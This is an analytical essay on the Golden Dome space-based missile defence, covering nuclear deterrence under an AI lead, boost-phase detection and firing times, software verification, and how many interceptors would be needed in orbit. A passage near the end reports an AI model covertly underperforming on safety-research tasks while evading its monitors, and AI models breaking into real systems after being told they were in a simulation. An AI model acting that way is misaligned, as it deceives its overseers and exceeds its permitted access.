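In August 2026 Guetlein said that all 12 companies looked set to continue past the first gate, though he had not yet seen the results. But on 30 November Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut five companies from parts of the competition for performing poorly at that gate. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems were cut from the group writing the software to control the armed satellites. Booz Allen and Firefly Aerospace, which owns another of the 12 original firms, SciTec, were cut from the group working on how to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. It is unclear from the reports whether Booz Allen's trouble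 was related to the weight problem that Wright identified.

SpaceX is still competing on hardware, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, and is still working on two satellite networks for Golden Dome. El Financiero's *Musk se queda fuera de la ‘Cúpula Dorada’* (2026), a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly among the remaining competitors. The cuts show that some well-funded companies struggled with the easiest of the four gates, but they do not by themselves show that the interceptors are failing, because a prize competition is meant to drop weak competitors.

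Even a company that passes all four may not get to build anything. Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan for the "development and deployment" of space-based interceptors, but in April 2026 Guetlein told Congress that he would not produce them unless they were "affordable and scalable", because he had other options. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) took this to mean that the interceptors were no longer an intrinsic part of the programme. It also found that the $1.39 billion the Pentagon had requested for 2027 under the heading "space-based interceptors" would pay for a satellite communications network.

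In November, Senate appropriators backed Golden Dome but objected to the Pentagon's plan to fund most of it through one-off spending bills, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). On top of the programme's regular budget request of about $400 million, they offered $9.4 billion instead of the $17.1 billion the Pentagon wanted. They also asked for an independent cost estimate, because the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $1.2 trillion over 20 years is so far from Guetlein's $185 billion.

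## The case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Advocates of a limited defence mostly accept that nuclear retaliation will still deter large attacks. Another group, mainly international security scholars, thinks it would do so even if one country had much better AI than its rivals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* and developed it further in their interview with 80,000 Hours.

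They expect the winner of an AI race to be richer and better armed, but still unable to dictate to a rival that can retaliate. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have had little success in making Pyongyang do anything it strongly opposes.

### Three routes to losing a second strike

The leading state could escape this limit only if one of Lalwani's three routes worked: a disarming first strike, an attack on communications, or missile defence.

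Destroying an enemy's nuclear forces is mostly a problem for AI as operator, because satellite images and intercepted signals already accumulate faster than analysts can read them. AI could greatly narrow the search for mobile launchers, but the attack would have to hit hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea almost simultaneously. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even finding every target would not be enough. Someone has to pass a launcher's position to the forces that will strike it, and the launcher may move before their weapons arrive.

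An attacker could try to prevent retaliation without intercepting missiles by cutting the communications that carry launch orders. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI-assisted hacking was the most plausible way to do this, and also the hardest to assess. Nuclear states have built their command and communication systems to survive attack, with several independent networks, command aircraft and bunkers 700 metres underground. A state that discovered the hacking might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Retaliation might also go ahead without orders from the leadership, so a cyberattack might only delay it. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to pass launch authority downwards if the leadership stopped responding,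 though Horowitz notes that accounts differ on whether it was ever fully in service.

AI could aid interception by telling warheads from decoys and by designing lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that AI would have to learn to recognise decoys from data that rivals have good reason to hide. Rivals could even alter their own missile tests to mislead it. Attackers could also launch from unexpected directions or attack the defence directly.

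Their economic argument has weakened since they made it. They assume that decoys and missiles will stay cheaper than interceptors, but Pimpale argued almost a year later that AI engineering could reverse this. They also consider the routes mostly one at a time, while he combines an imperfect first strike with an imperfect defence. They do recognise one combination, in which a cyberattack delays retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down more launchers and submarines. They have to rely on broader arguments about certainty, time and testing to answer combinations in general.

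### Certainty and doubt

They argue mainly that a rival can deter an attacker, who needs near certainty, just by creating doubt. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy and deception, and then launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

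A simple model shows why an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. Suppose the attacker gains *G* if its attack succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. If it waits, it faces a chance *q* of a nuclear war in which it also loses *L*. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the chance of success is above (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *G*/*L*).

| Chance of nuclear war if the attacker waits | Success needed if the gain is 1% of the loss | Success needed if the gain is 10% of the loss |
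|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 89% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

In peacetime, an attacker needs something close to the certainty that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe, so a rival can deter it by creating a few percent of doubt that the attack would succeed. In a severe crisis, the same doubt might not deter it. The size of the gain also matters, because a leader who expected victory to bring permanent world dominance might value it at far more than a tenth of the loss.

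Winter-Levy thinks real leaders would be more cautious than this. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but never used that advantage to attack the Soviets. American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike and did not want to be seen as the aggressors.

### How many surviving warheads are enough

The model treats failure as all or nothing, but a first strike and a defence might together reduce the damage without eliminating it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much that would matter. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. The rival view, called damage limitation, has long been US government policy. Its supporters see a huge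 difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think the ability to limit damage makes American threats more credible.

This may be the most important disagreement for judging an AI-built shield. On the academic view, a shield has almost no effect until it is nearly perfect. On the damage-limitation view, every improvement is useful, and a government might pay for a defence that nobody expected to stop every missile. Winter-Levy regards the choice between these views as political rather than technical.

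The academic view is also more convincing for Russia than for China. If ten percent of their warheads survived an attack, Russia would have about 160 mounted missile warheads left, while China might have only three or four deployed warheads. If the attack also destroyed China's stored warheads, a modest defence might stop the survivors. China could fix this by deploying more of its warheads, so the argument for its deterrent depends heavily on whether it would have time to do so.

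### Changing an arsenal faster than building a shield

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive. Missile defences take years to develop, and rivals would start responding long before they were complete. China is already on course to expand its arsenal from about 600 warheads to 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Golden Dome's second stage is due the same year, when a shield sized for today's Chinese arsenal would face two and a half times as many warheads.

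States could respond without advanced technology. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear arsenals may resist interference from advanced AI partly because they are simple. The weapons are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, and the missiles can work with technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. A frightened government could also give more people the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Giving more people authority could be quick, since it mostly means changing orders. Goldstein and Salib consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous but think a government might take them anyway.

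Rivals would see a state putting interceptors in orbit, but Winter-Levy pointed out that they might not notice when a state got much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. A rival that did not know its launchers could now be found would have no reason to hide them better. The case for deterrence is therefore stronger against interceptors in orbit than against an AI that learns to find launchers in old satellite images.

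### Betting a country on an untested system

The leader could not rehearse the whole operation beforehand. It could test an interceptor against a target missile, but it could not practise against all of the rival's submarines at once. It also could not try its malware on the rival's real command network without risking war. AI simulations would have the same weakness as simulations of the rival's decoys, because the rival keeps its real systems secret.

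The rival cannot fully test its retaliation either. It has never launched its whole arsenal after absorbing a nuclear attack, and some of its missiles would probably fail. But it can deter an attack without knowing that its retaliation would work perfectly, because the attacker cannot be sure that the retaliation would fail.

### AI for the side that hides

Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that AI could help hide nuclear weapons as much as find them. A state could use AI to insert fake images into an opponent's satellite feeds, or to run underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Rehman expects the advantage to swing back and forth, so a decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise while it lasted. He argues that AI would "accelerate and distort" deterrence without ending it.

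Horowitz suggests that uncrewed bombers or submarines could also help states with small arsenals. With no crew to bring home, they could stay out for months, which might make them harder to destroy than ones that must keep returning to base. But most governments would probably reject them if they thought using them meant losing control of nuclear weapons. Russia is the exception, with its nuclear-armed underwater drone.

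These arguments apply most clearly to a state with capable AI of its own. Russia could still cover roads with netting, but its fakes would be less likely to fool an opponent with much better AI.

### How large and how sudden a lead

Winter-Levy argues that the answer depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a window opens in which a disarming strike might work. Something like this happened during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes much better at tracking Soviet submarines than the Soviets realised, partly because the Soviets were slow to make their submarines quieter, but the advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

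Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". Neither Lalwani nor Winter-Levy says how long a lead would be enough. They expect some obstacles to remain, because armed forces take a long time to test new systems and rewrite their plans, and leaders may still refuse to gamble. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has argued that some of the problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, but Winter-Levy would not go that far.

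The political scientist James Fearon makes fewer concessions. He argues that advanced AI will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another, according to a summary of his essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also describes his view, which is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. If he is right, the size of a country's lead in AI hardly matters. Others cited in that paper think espionage would make any lead short-lived. That seems more plausible for software than for a missile shield, since a rival that stole the designs would still have to build the satellites.

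*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* treats the speed of scientific progress as a bigger worry. Submarines take so long to replace that a large acceleration in science might make it impossible to stay ahead of an adversary's ways of defeating them. The paper still concludes that constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to respond devastatingly, but at the risk of an arms race.

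To adapt in time, rivals must also know about the threat. British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles within days of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Rehman expects no comparable signal when a state first develops superintelligence. This seriously weakens the argument that rivals would respond in time, although they could still see the shield itself once construction began.

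### What surviving deterrence would protect

Some of these writers think arsenals could survive while the world became more dangerous. In a set of articles on this question published by the Texas National Security Review in spring 2026, Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to take risks such as handing missile warning to an algorithm. A state that wrongly believed a shield was about to disarm it might still take those risks. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz considers only AI built for particular tasks, so his doubts about tracking submarines and launchers do not cover scenarios involving superintelligence.

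Trinkunas and Lin (2026) are more pessimistic in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the same set. They argue that new technologies in general are affecting stability so much that "the assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer hold". This challenges the argument from doubt, which assumes that an uncertain leader will hold back. Rehman thinks uncertainty about the nuclear balance could either discourage a first strike or drive arms racing and more aggressive spying.

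Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether advanced AI would break deterrence, and they point out that even an intact arsenal protects less than people tend to assume. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to fight a nuclear war over it. If the United States lost the AI race but kept its arsenal, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. But it might lose one proxy war after another, and it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

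*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a leading state might demand a series of concessions, each too small to justify nuclear war, while using AI-written propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. But nobody can be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear response. Winter-Levy adds that states have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns, though nobody has yet tried it with a large lead in advanced AI.

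## Detecting a launch and deciding to fire in time

A boost-phase defence has to fire at a missile before anyone can be sure where the missile is going. If the defence fires too late, its interceptors cannot get there in time, but if it fires too early, it may shoot at the wrong thing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a would-be attacker can rarely be certain enough to strike, and much of the uncertainty about a space-based shield comes from the first two minutes after launch. AI as operator can also help most in those two minutes, because software can finish in a fraction of a second checks that would take a crew half a minute.

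### A 180-second burn

Wright considers a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds and can fly 10,000 km. Its exhaust is bright from ignition, but cloud can hide it from the defence for the first 30 seconds, until the missile has climbed to about 7 km. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, trace that height to a 2003 study by American physicists, who based it on cloud cover over the middle latitudes. A liquid-fuel missile climbs more slowly and takes about 45 seconds to reach 7 km. A sensitive satellite might detect the plume sooner on a clear day, but an attacker can wait for a cloudy one.

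Radar cannot fill the gap against a large country, because a missile launched from deep inside it starts out below the radar's horizon. Arthur and Samanta Roy (2004) calculated in *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, that radars on the ground or on aircraft might take more than two minutes to detect a missile launched from the interior of Iran.

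Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the defence builds a track of the missile. A single infrared satellite measures the direction of the plume but not its distance, so the defence needs views from at least two angles to fix the missile's position, and several positions to estimate its speed and heading. Wright estimates that this takes 15 seconds. The track gives the defence a firing solution, meaning which interceptors could reach the missile and where they would meet it. Signals add little delay, since they take about an eighth of a second to reach the ground even from a satellite 36,000 km up. Communication can take longer if the data has to pass between systems that were not designed to work together, or if a link fails.

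The next 30 seconds are optional. The American Physical Society calls them decision time, which the defence can use to check whether it has detected a long-range missile, some other rocket or a spoof, and whether its sensors are working properly. By 75 seconds the missile has travelled about 70 km and dropped its first stage, so the defence can confirm whether it burns solid or liquid fuel and therefore roughly how long it will keep accelerating.

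If the defence fires at 75 seconds, the interceptor has 100 seconds to arrive, because it has to hit the missile at least 5 seconds before burnout. Wright calculates that a missile stopped 4 seconds early could still fly 8,000 km, far enough to reach the north-western United States from North Korea. Protecting Alaska would mean hitting it about 12 seconds early. Some missiles may have to be hit even earlier. In the American Physical Society's model, North Korea's Hwasong-18 burns for 170 seconds, but the defence would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch to protect Boston. An interceptor fired at 75 seconds would have 70 seconds to get there.

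The interceptor would also have to find its target on arrival. The plume that makes the missile easy to detect is much brighter than the rocket body the kill vehicle has to hit. The American Physical Society notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a solution.

### The satellites in orbit in 2026

The United States has watched for missile launches from space since 1970, when it put up the first Defense Support Program satellite. These satellites spun, so their telescopes swept the Earth once every ten seconds, and getting three looks at a missile took at least 20 seconds. That was good enough for warning but slow for aiming. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

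Their successor is the Space-Based Infrared System. MeriTalk describes six dedicated satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and two more sensors on classified satellites that pass high over the polar regions. Arthur and Samanta Roy assumed that this system, or one like it, would allow a release time of about 60 seconds. That is probably closer to what the United States could do today than Wright's 45 seconds.

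The first replacement satellite, part of the Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared system, is late. It was due to launch in late 2025, then in March 2026 at the earliest. RTX (2026), whose subsidiary Raytheon makes the sensor, said in April that the satellite was complete, but OutRocket's *USSF-57* now lists the launch for 2027. The Space Force also wants to drop the planned polar satellites and cover the Arctic from lower orbits instead. Members of the House Armed Services Committee disagreed and restored $415 million for the polar satellites, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*.

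Satellites in low orbit matter more for aiming, because they are much closer to the missile and can observe it from several angles. Each covers only a small part of the Earth, so the defence needs many. The Space Force's Space Development Agency is building a network of them in batches called tranches. Tranche 1 will have 126 satellites to relay data, 28 to track missiles and four for missile defence demonstrations, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches 21 communications satellites for the Space Development Agency* (2026). The first four launches had put 84 satellites in orbit by October 2026, as ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* reports, and all 84 were relays.

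The agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said in September that he hoped to have the whole tranche in orbit within six to eight months, according to Defense Daily's *Second Tranche 1 Data Layer Satellite Launch Weeks Away*. Tranche 2 will add 54 tracking satellites, but only some will carry sensors precise enough to guide interceptors (Oxford, 2026, *Sierra Space finishes first plane of SDA missile tracking satellite structures*). The relays have also had trouble. In March 2026 Sandhoo said the agency was about three months behind with its checks and had not yet begun linking the Tranche 1 satellites by laser, according to Defense Daily's *Next SDA Tranche 1 Launches Likely In May Or June, Director Says*.

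The United States can detect a large missile launch almost anywhere, but it is still launching the satellites that would let it track the missile precisely within seconds of detection. AI used for engineering might speed up later batches of these satellites or produce more sensitive sensors, but software alone cannot track a missile that is outside the sensors' view.

### What an AI operator could shorten

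Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants AI mainly to combine data from military, commercial and allied sensors. He also wants it to help choose the best weapon for each threat, guide the engagement and assess whether the shot worked.

| Seconds after launch | Event | What sets the time | What an AI operator could change |
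|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Satellites reliably detect the missile | Cloud, rate of climb, sensor sensitivity | Little, unless it can pick out fainter signals |
| 45 | First firing solution | Number of satellites with a view, and their angles | Perhaps a few seconds |
| 75 | Defence fires after 30 seconds of decision time | Choice | Most or all of the 30 seconds |
| 175 | Last useful moment to hit | The missile's speed and range | Nothing |

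Assigning interceptors to targets has never been the slow step when only a few missiles are launched. Good software would matter more against a large salvo, with dozens of missiles and hundreds of interceptors to assign.

Classification is the more promising use. An AI operator could compare the brightness and acceleration of the plume with records of earlier launches and identify the type of missile before the first stage burns out. If it could do this as confidently at 45 seconds as a crew could at 75, the interceptor would gain 30 seconds of flight. In the denser of the two constellations Wright examines, those 30 seconds would cut each satellite's weight from about 2.5 tonnes to less than 0.9 tonnes, because the interceptor could fly more slowly. Releasing interceptors sooner would also reduce the number needed in orbit. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning and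 better sensors might save time, but calls the improvements "as-yet-unquantified".

An AI operator cannot classify a missile before a sensor detects it, or work out where it is going before it turns in that direction. A missile that reaches 7 km after 30 seconds at a steady acceleration is less than 2 km up after 15 seconds, probably below any cloud and still pointing almost straight up. At that point, a weapon aimed at Chicago looks much the same as a rocket carrying a weather satellite. A missile can also change course later. The American Physical Society describes a "dog-leg", in which a missile sets off towards the north-eastern United States and then veers towards Alaska, giving up some range to mislead the defence.

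### What it costs to fire too early

When Booz Allen Hamilton presented its proposed constellation in 2025, its speakers seemed to suggest that AI tracking would let the interceptors fire very early. Wright doubts that firing that early would be a good idea even if it were possible, because it would require more steering fuel and waste shots.

A small error in the track grows quickly. If the defence misjudges the missile's average acceleration by 3 metres per second squared, which is less than a tenth of the true figure, its predicted meeting point is off by about 15 km after 100 seconds and 25 km after 130 seconds. The interceptor can correct for this in flight as better data arrives, but later corrections need a larger change in speed. Moving 25 km sideways takes a speed change of 0.25 km per second if the interceptor starts 100 seconds before impact, and 2.5 km per second if it starts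 10 seconds before, which is the most that Wright's kill vehicle can manage.

Fuel and tanks for steering already increase the kill vehicle's weight from about 30 kg to 95 kg. By a rough calculation from these figures, raising its steering capacity from 2.5 to 3 km per second would bring the weight to around 125 kg, and the booster would have to grow in proportion.

I would not push this too far as an argument for waiting until 75 seconds.

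The heavier interceptor, fired at 45 seconds, would still need a satellite of only about 1.1 tonnes, less than half the weight of one built to fire at 75 seconds. The fuel penalty matters more for earlier shots, when the track is very poor. A 2012 National Academies study, which the American Physical Society cites, found that firing before 45 seconds is counterproductive.

The better reason to wait is that interceptors are scarce. In most of the sky, Wright's denser constellation has one or two interceptors within reach of any missile, so a shot at a harmless rocket may leave none for the next missile. An attacker could exploit this by launching cheap rockets to use up the interceptors.

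Some estimates nevertheless assume very fast release. Lair and colleagues consider release times of 45, 30 and 15 seconds. The 30-second time comes from the physicist Gregory Canavan, who argued in 2003 that the next generation of infrared satellites would make it possible. Release within 15 seconds would need a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated system for giving orders. Lair and colleagues infer from their own modelling that a recent Congressional Budget Office report used a time close to 15 seconds, though the report does not state its assumption. They warn that such a fast release would leave practically no time for a decision, and that the defence might fire at peaceful space launches or at sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments to high altitude and fall back.

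The world now makes roughly 300 orbital launches a year. If the software wrongly fired at one in a thousand, it would attack a peaceful rocket about once every three years. It could check each launch against a list of announced ones, but an attacker could announce a space launch and fire a missile instead. Firing by mistake could also be dangerous because of where the interceptors would land. The American Physical Society expects the defence to fire several interceptors over China, and perhaps dozens, to stop a North Korean missile. Any that missed would come down in China or Russia.

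### Who decides to fire

Guetlein wants Golden Dome's operators to be able to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to move towards full automation as a battle speeds up. In the midcourse phase, a crew has time to consider each shot, so it can choose how much to automate. The boost phase is too short for that, and the interceptors would be nearly useless without automation.

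In Arthur and Samanta Roy's sequence, the system alerts a commander and waits for permission to fire, unless the commander has authorised firing in advance. Thirty seconds might be enough for a trained crew to veto an obvious mistake, but it is unlikely to be enough for the kind of judgement Stanislav Petrov made in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide. He concluded that it was a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real American attack to start with only five missiles. That reasoning depended on knowing how wars start, which infrared sensors don't measure.

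People would therefore control a boost-phase defence mostly by deciding in advance when to arm the interceptors, which countries' launches to cover and what the software must confirm before it fires. Arming the system only in a crisis would greatly reduce the risk of shooting down a peaceful rocket, but would leave it off during a surprise attack on the national leadership, one of the two threats Guetlein says he is prioritising. Better classification of launches by AI would make this choice easier, but people would still have to make it.

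### Parnas and the software nobody could test

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas made a more basic objection, that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software. The Strategic Defense Initiative had appointed him to a panel on computing for battle management, which meant tracking targets and assigning weapons. He resigned that June and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

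He began by arguing that software fails differently from bridges. If a bridge holds a 10-tonne lorry and a 30-tonne lorry, it will hold a 20-tonne one. A program can handle the first two cases and crash on the one in between, and a large program has far too many possible states for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. In practice, large programs become reliable because people use them for years and fix what goes wrong. Missile defence software could not become reliable this way, because its designers could not know exactly what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, they could not rehearse a nuclear war, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct an error.

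Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's most important operating system, disagreed with Parnas and told senators that existing methods were good enough to build the software. Other critics pointed to the telephone network, a huge and widely distributed system that rarely failed, although engineers had debugged it through decades of daily use. The most substantial reply came from the panel Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group. It agreed that a tightly centralised design was a mistake and recommended loosely connected groups of weapons, each simple enough to test separately. Brilliant Pebbles later took this idea further. Parnas answered that the groups could still fail together because they would share data and targets. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's, finding a significant chance of catastrophic failure the first time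 anyone used the system in a war.

Parnas had rejected the idea that artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proof could save the project. Two of the three look very different in 2026. AI agents now write very large programs quickly. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes GitHub using them to rebuild one of its products as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the directing.

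Proof now takes much less human work as well. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the core of a small operating system, about 9,000 lines of code, met its specification, and the project took around 20 person-years. In 2026 AI agents working under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Verifying software is a different task, but it uses the same kind of tools.

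This answers a good part of Parnas's objection, because a proof covers all of a program's states, while testing only samples them. Developers could plausibly prove that a battle manager never assigns the same interceptor twice, never sends an order to fire without valid authorisation and always finishes its calculations in time. Such proofs would rule out the kinds of errors that worried Parnas when he wrote about untested states.

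A proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification, which has to include assumptions about the enemy. Proving that the software recognises every missile in its library does not show that it will recognise one with a new motor. It is also unclear how anyone would write a specification for a neural network that recognises launches, since people train such networks because they cannot spell out the rules. AI systems playing the attacker might find many cases the specification missed before the enemy did, but they would also have to guess at hardware the enemy keeps secret.

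Some parts of the system can be tested more realistically than Parnas's argument suggests. Satellites constantly observe real launches, so developers could connect the software to live data, leave the interceptors disarmed and record every time it would have fired. At 300 launches a year, it would take about ten years without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate of wrongful firing was below one in a thousand launches. That is slow but possible, and it would test for the danger Lair and colleagues worry about. Parnas's objection still holds for a large salvo, with jamming and some of the system's satellites already destroyed, because developers would learn much less from this test about how the system would perform in those conditions.

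With recent AI models, software might work against its operators' wishes without anyone noticing, a problem Parnas did not have to consider. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16 percent on matching tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. The model did not disclose this, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and an order to fire on a rocket over China could also raise such doubts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different failure, in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real computer systems, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.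 Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but a missile defence that runs constant exercises could hardly rely on a model that confuses them with war. Developers could reduce both risks by using narrow, specialised software in the firing sequence instead of general-purpose models. General-purpose models would probably still write much of that software, so people would have to check it for deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones.

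## How many interceptors would have to be in orbit

A boost-phase defence needs far more interceptors in orbit than it could fire at one attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Think about Space-Based Missile Defense* explains that interceptors have to orbit at about 300 to 500 km to reach a missile in time, and that a satellite that low cannot stay above one place. A satellite can stay above one place only if it orbits about 36,000 km above the equator, and an interceptor would take hours to come down from there.

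A satellite 300 km up moves at about 7.7 km per second and circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes. Suppose its interceptor can travel 600 km before a missile's motors burn out. The satellite is useful against a launch site only while it is within 600 km of the site, which is at most about two and a half minutes per pass. By its next orbit the Earth has turned, and the satellite may pass too far to one side to help.

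The defence therefore has to spread interceptors around a whole belt of sky so that one is always within reach of a given launch point. The number this takes is called the absentee ratio. An attacker can multiply the number of interceptors needed by firing a salvo. According to the American Physical Society, the satellites' motion brings fresh interceptors into place after about 200 seconds, so missiles launched at longer intervals can be treated as separate attacks. Missiles launched within that time each need their own interceptor within reach.

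### The Canavan-Teller formula

Lair and colleagues estimate the numbers with a formula from Canavan and Teller's 1990 case for orbiting interceptors, when the threat was the Soviet Union's fields of heavy SS-18 missiles. It compares two areas. Satellites whose orbits reach latitude *L* pass over a belt of the Earth between *L* north and *L* south, which has an area of 4π*R*² sin *L*. Each interceptor can reach a circle around itself, with a radius equal to its speed multiplied by the time it has. Dividing the belt by the circle gives the absentee ratio, and multiplying by the number of missiles gives the size of the constellation:

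*N* = *S* × sin *L* × 4*R*² ÷ (*v* × (*T* − *t*) + *r*)²

- *S* is the number of missiles in the salvo.
- *L* is the highest latitude that the defence covers.
- *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,378 km.
- *v* is the interceptor's speed.
- *T* is the missile's burn time and *t* is the release time.
- *r* is the radius of the launch area.

A wide launch area helps the defence slightly, because some interceptors too far away to reach missiles at its centre can still reach those at its edge. The time available matters much more, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of interceptors needed, while doubling the number of missiles launched at once doubles it.

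The formula is a first approximation, and most of its simplifications favour the defence. It assumes that interceptors reach full speed the instant they fire and never have to climb or dive to meet the missile. It also assumes that every shot hits, and that a hit counts even in the last second of the burn, when the missile is already fast enough to reach some of its targets. The result is an average, so a defence that averages one interceptor within reach will sometimes have two and sometimes none.

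The American Physical Society assumes that interceptors accelerate at ten times gravity. They would then take about 41 seconds to reach 4 km per second, and would cover about 80 km less than if they reached that speed instantly. This loss matters little against a slow-burning missile but a great deal against a fast-burning one.

Satellites spend more time near the northern and southern edges of the belt, so coverage is thicker there and thinner over the equator. Assuming an even spread can therefore overstate how many interceptors the defence needs. An interactive map from CSIS shows how the minimum number within reach varies with latitude. The American Physical Society thinks that orbits reaching only slightly beyond the latitude of the intercepts might cut the number needed by as much as half. But missiles aimed at different American cities would have to be hit at different latitudes, and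 the defence cannot know the targets in advance.

AI could help design these constellations, although existing optimisation software can already do so. In *Space-Based Boost-Phase Interception*, Lysander Rehnstrom, a US Marine Corps officer, used such software to find the smallest constellation that could still intercept missiles from the launch site hardest to cover. In the preliminary results, the best designs mixed several kinds of orbit, matched to the latitudes of enemy launch sites. Once the interceptors were reasonably fast, their placement mattered more than their speed.

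### One Chinese silo field

Hami, in north-western China, is the densest of the country's three large new silo fields, with 110 silos within a radius of about 25 km. Its northern edge is at 42.45 degrees north. Lair and colleagues assume that the field's solid-fuel missiles burn for 190 seconds. They base this estimate on similar missiles because outsiders have not seen a full burn.

If the defence fires 45 seconds after launch, its interceptors have 145 seconds to reach the missiles. At 4 km per second they can travel 580 km, and adding the 25 km radius of the missile field brings that to 605 km. A circle of that radius covers about 1.15 million square kilometres, which is 1/300 of the 345 million that the satellites pass over. Each satellite is therefore in range for less than five minutes a day, and the defence needs 300 interceptors in orbit for every one in range, a figure called the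 absentee ratio. Stopping 110 missiles would take about 33,000 interceptors. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network and the largest satellite constellation, has about 10,500 satellites. Interceptors in such low orbits would last about five years, so the owner would have to launch about 6,600 replacements every year.

These 33,007 interceptors would also cover every other launch site at the same latitude or closer to the equator, since they pass over all of them. The size of the constellation therefore depends on the largest salvo from one area, which may be a small part of the enemy's arsenal. But if China fired at the same time from Hami and from Yumen, a field of 120 silos roughly 400 km away, many of the same interceptors would be needed against both.

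A successful first strike would greatly reduce the number of interceptors needed. If only ten of Hami's missiles survived to be launched, the formula gives about 3,000. This supports Pimpale's idea of building a defence only against the missiles that survive a first strike, provided that they are few and scattered.

A surviving submarine would be much harder to defend against, because it launches all its missiles from one spot. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes a Russian submarine firing 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If those missiles burned for 180 seconds and the submarine could be at any latitude, the formula gives about 8,900 interceptors at a release time of 45 seconds. According to the same article, North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles at once, and a limited Russian or Chinese strike meant to coerce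 the United States might use a dozen.

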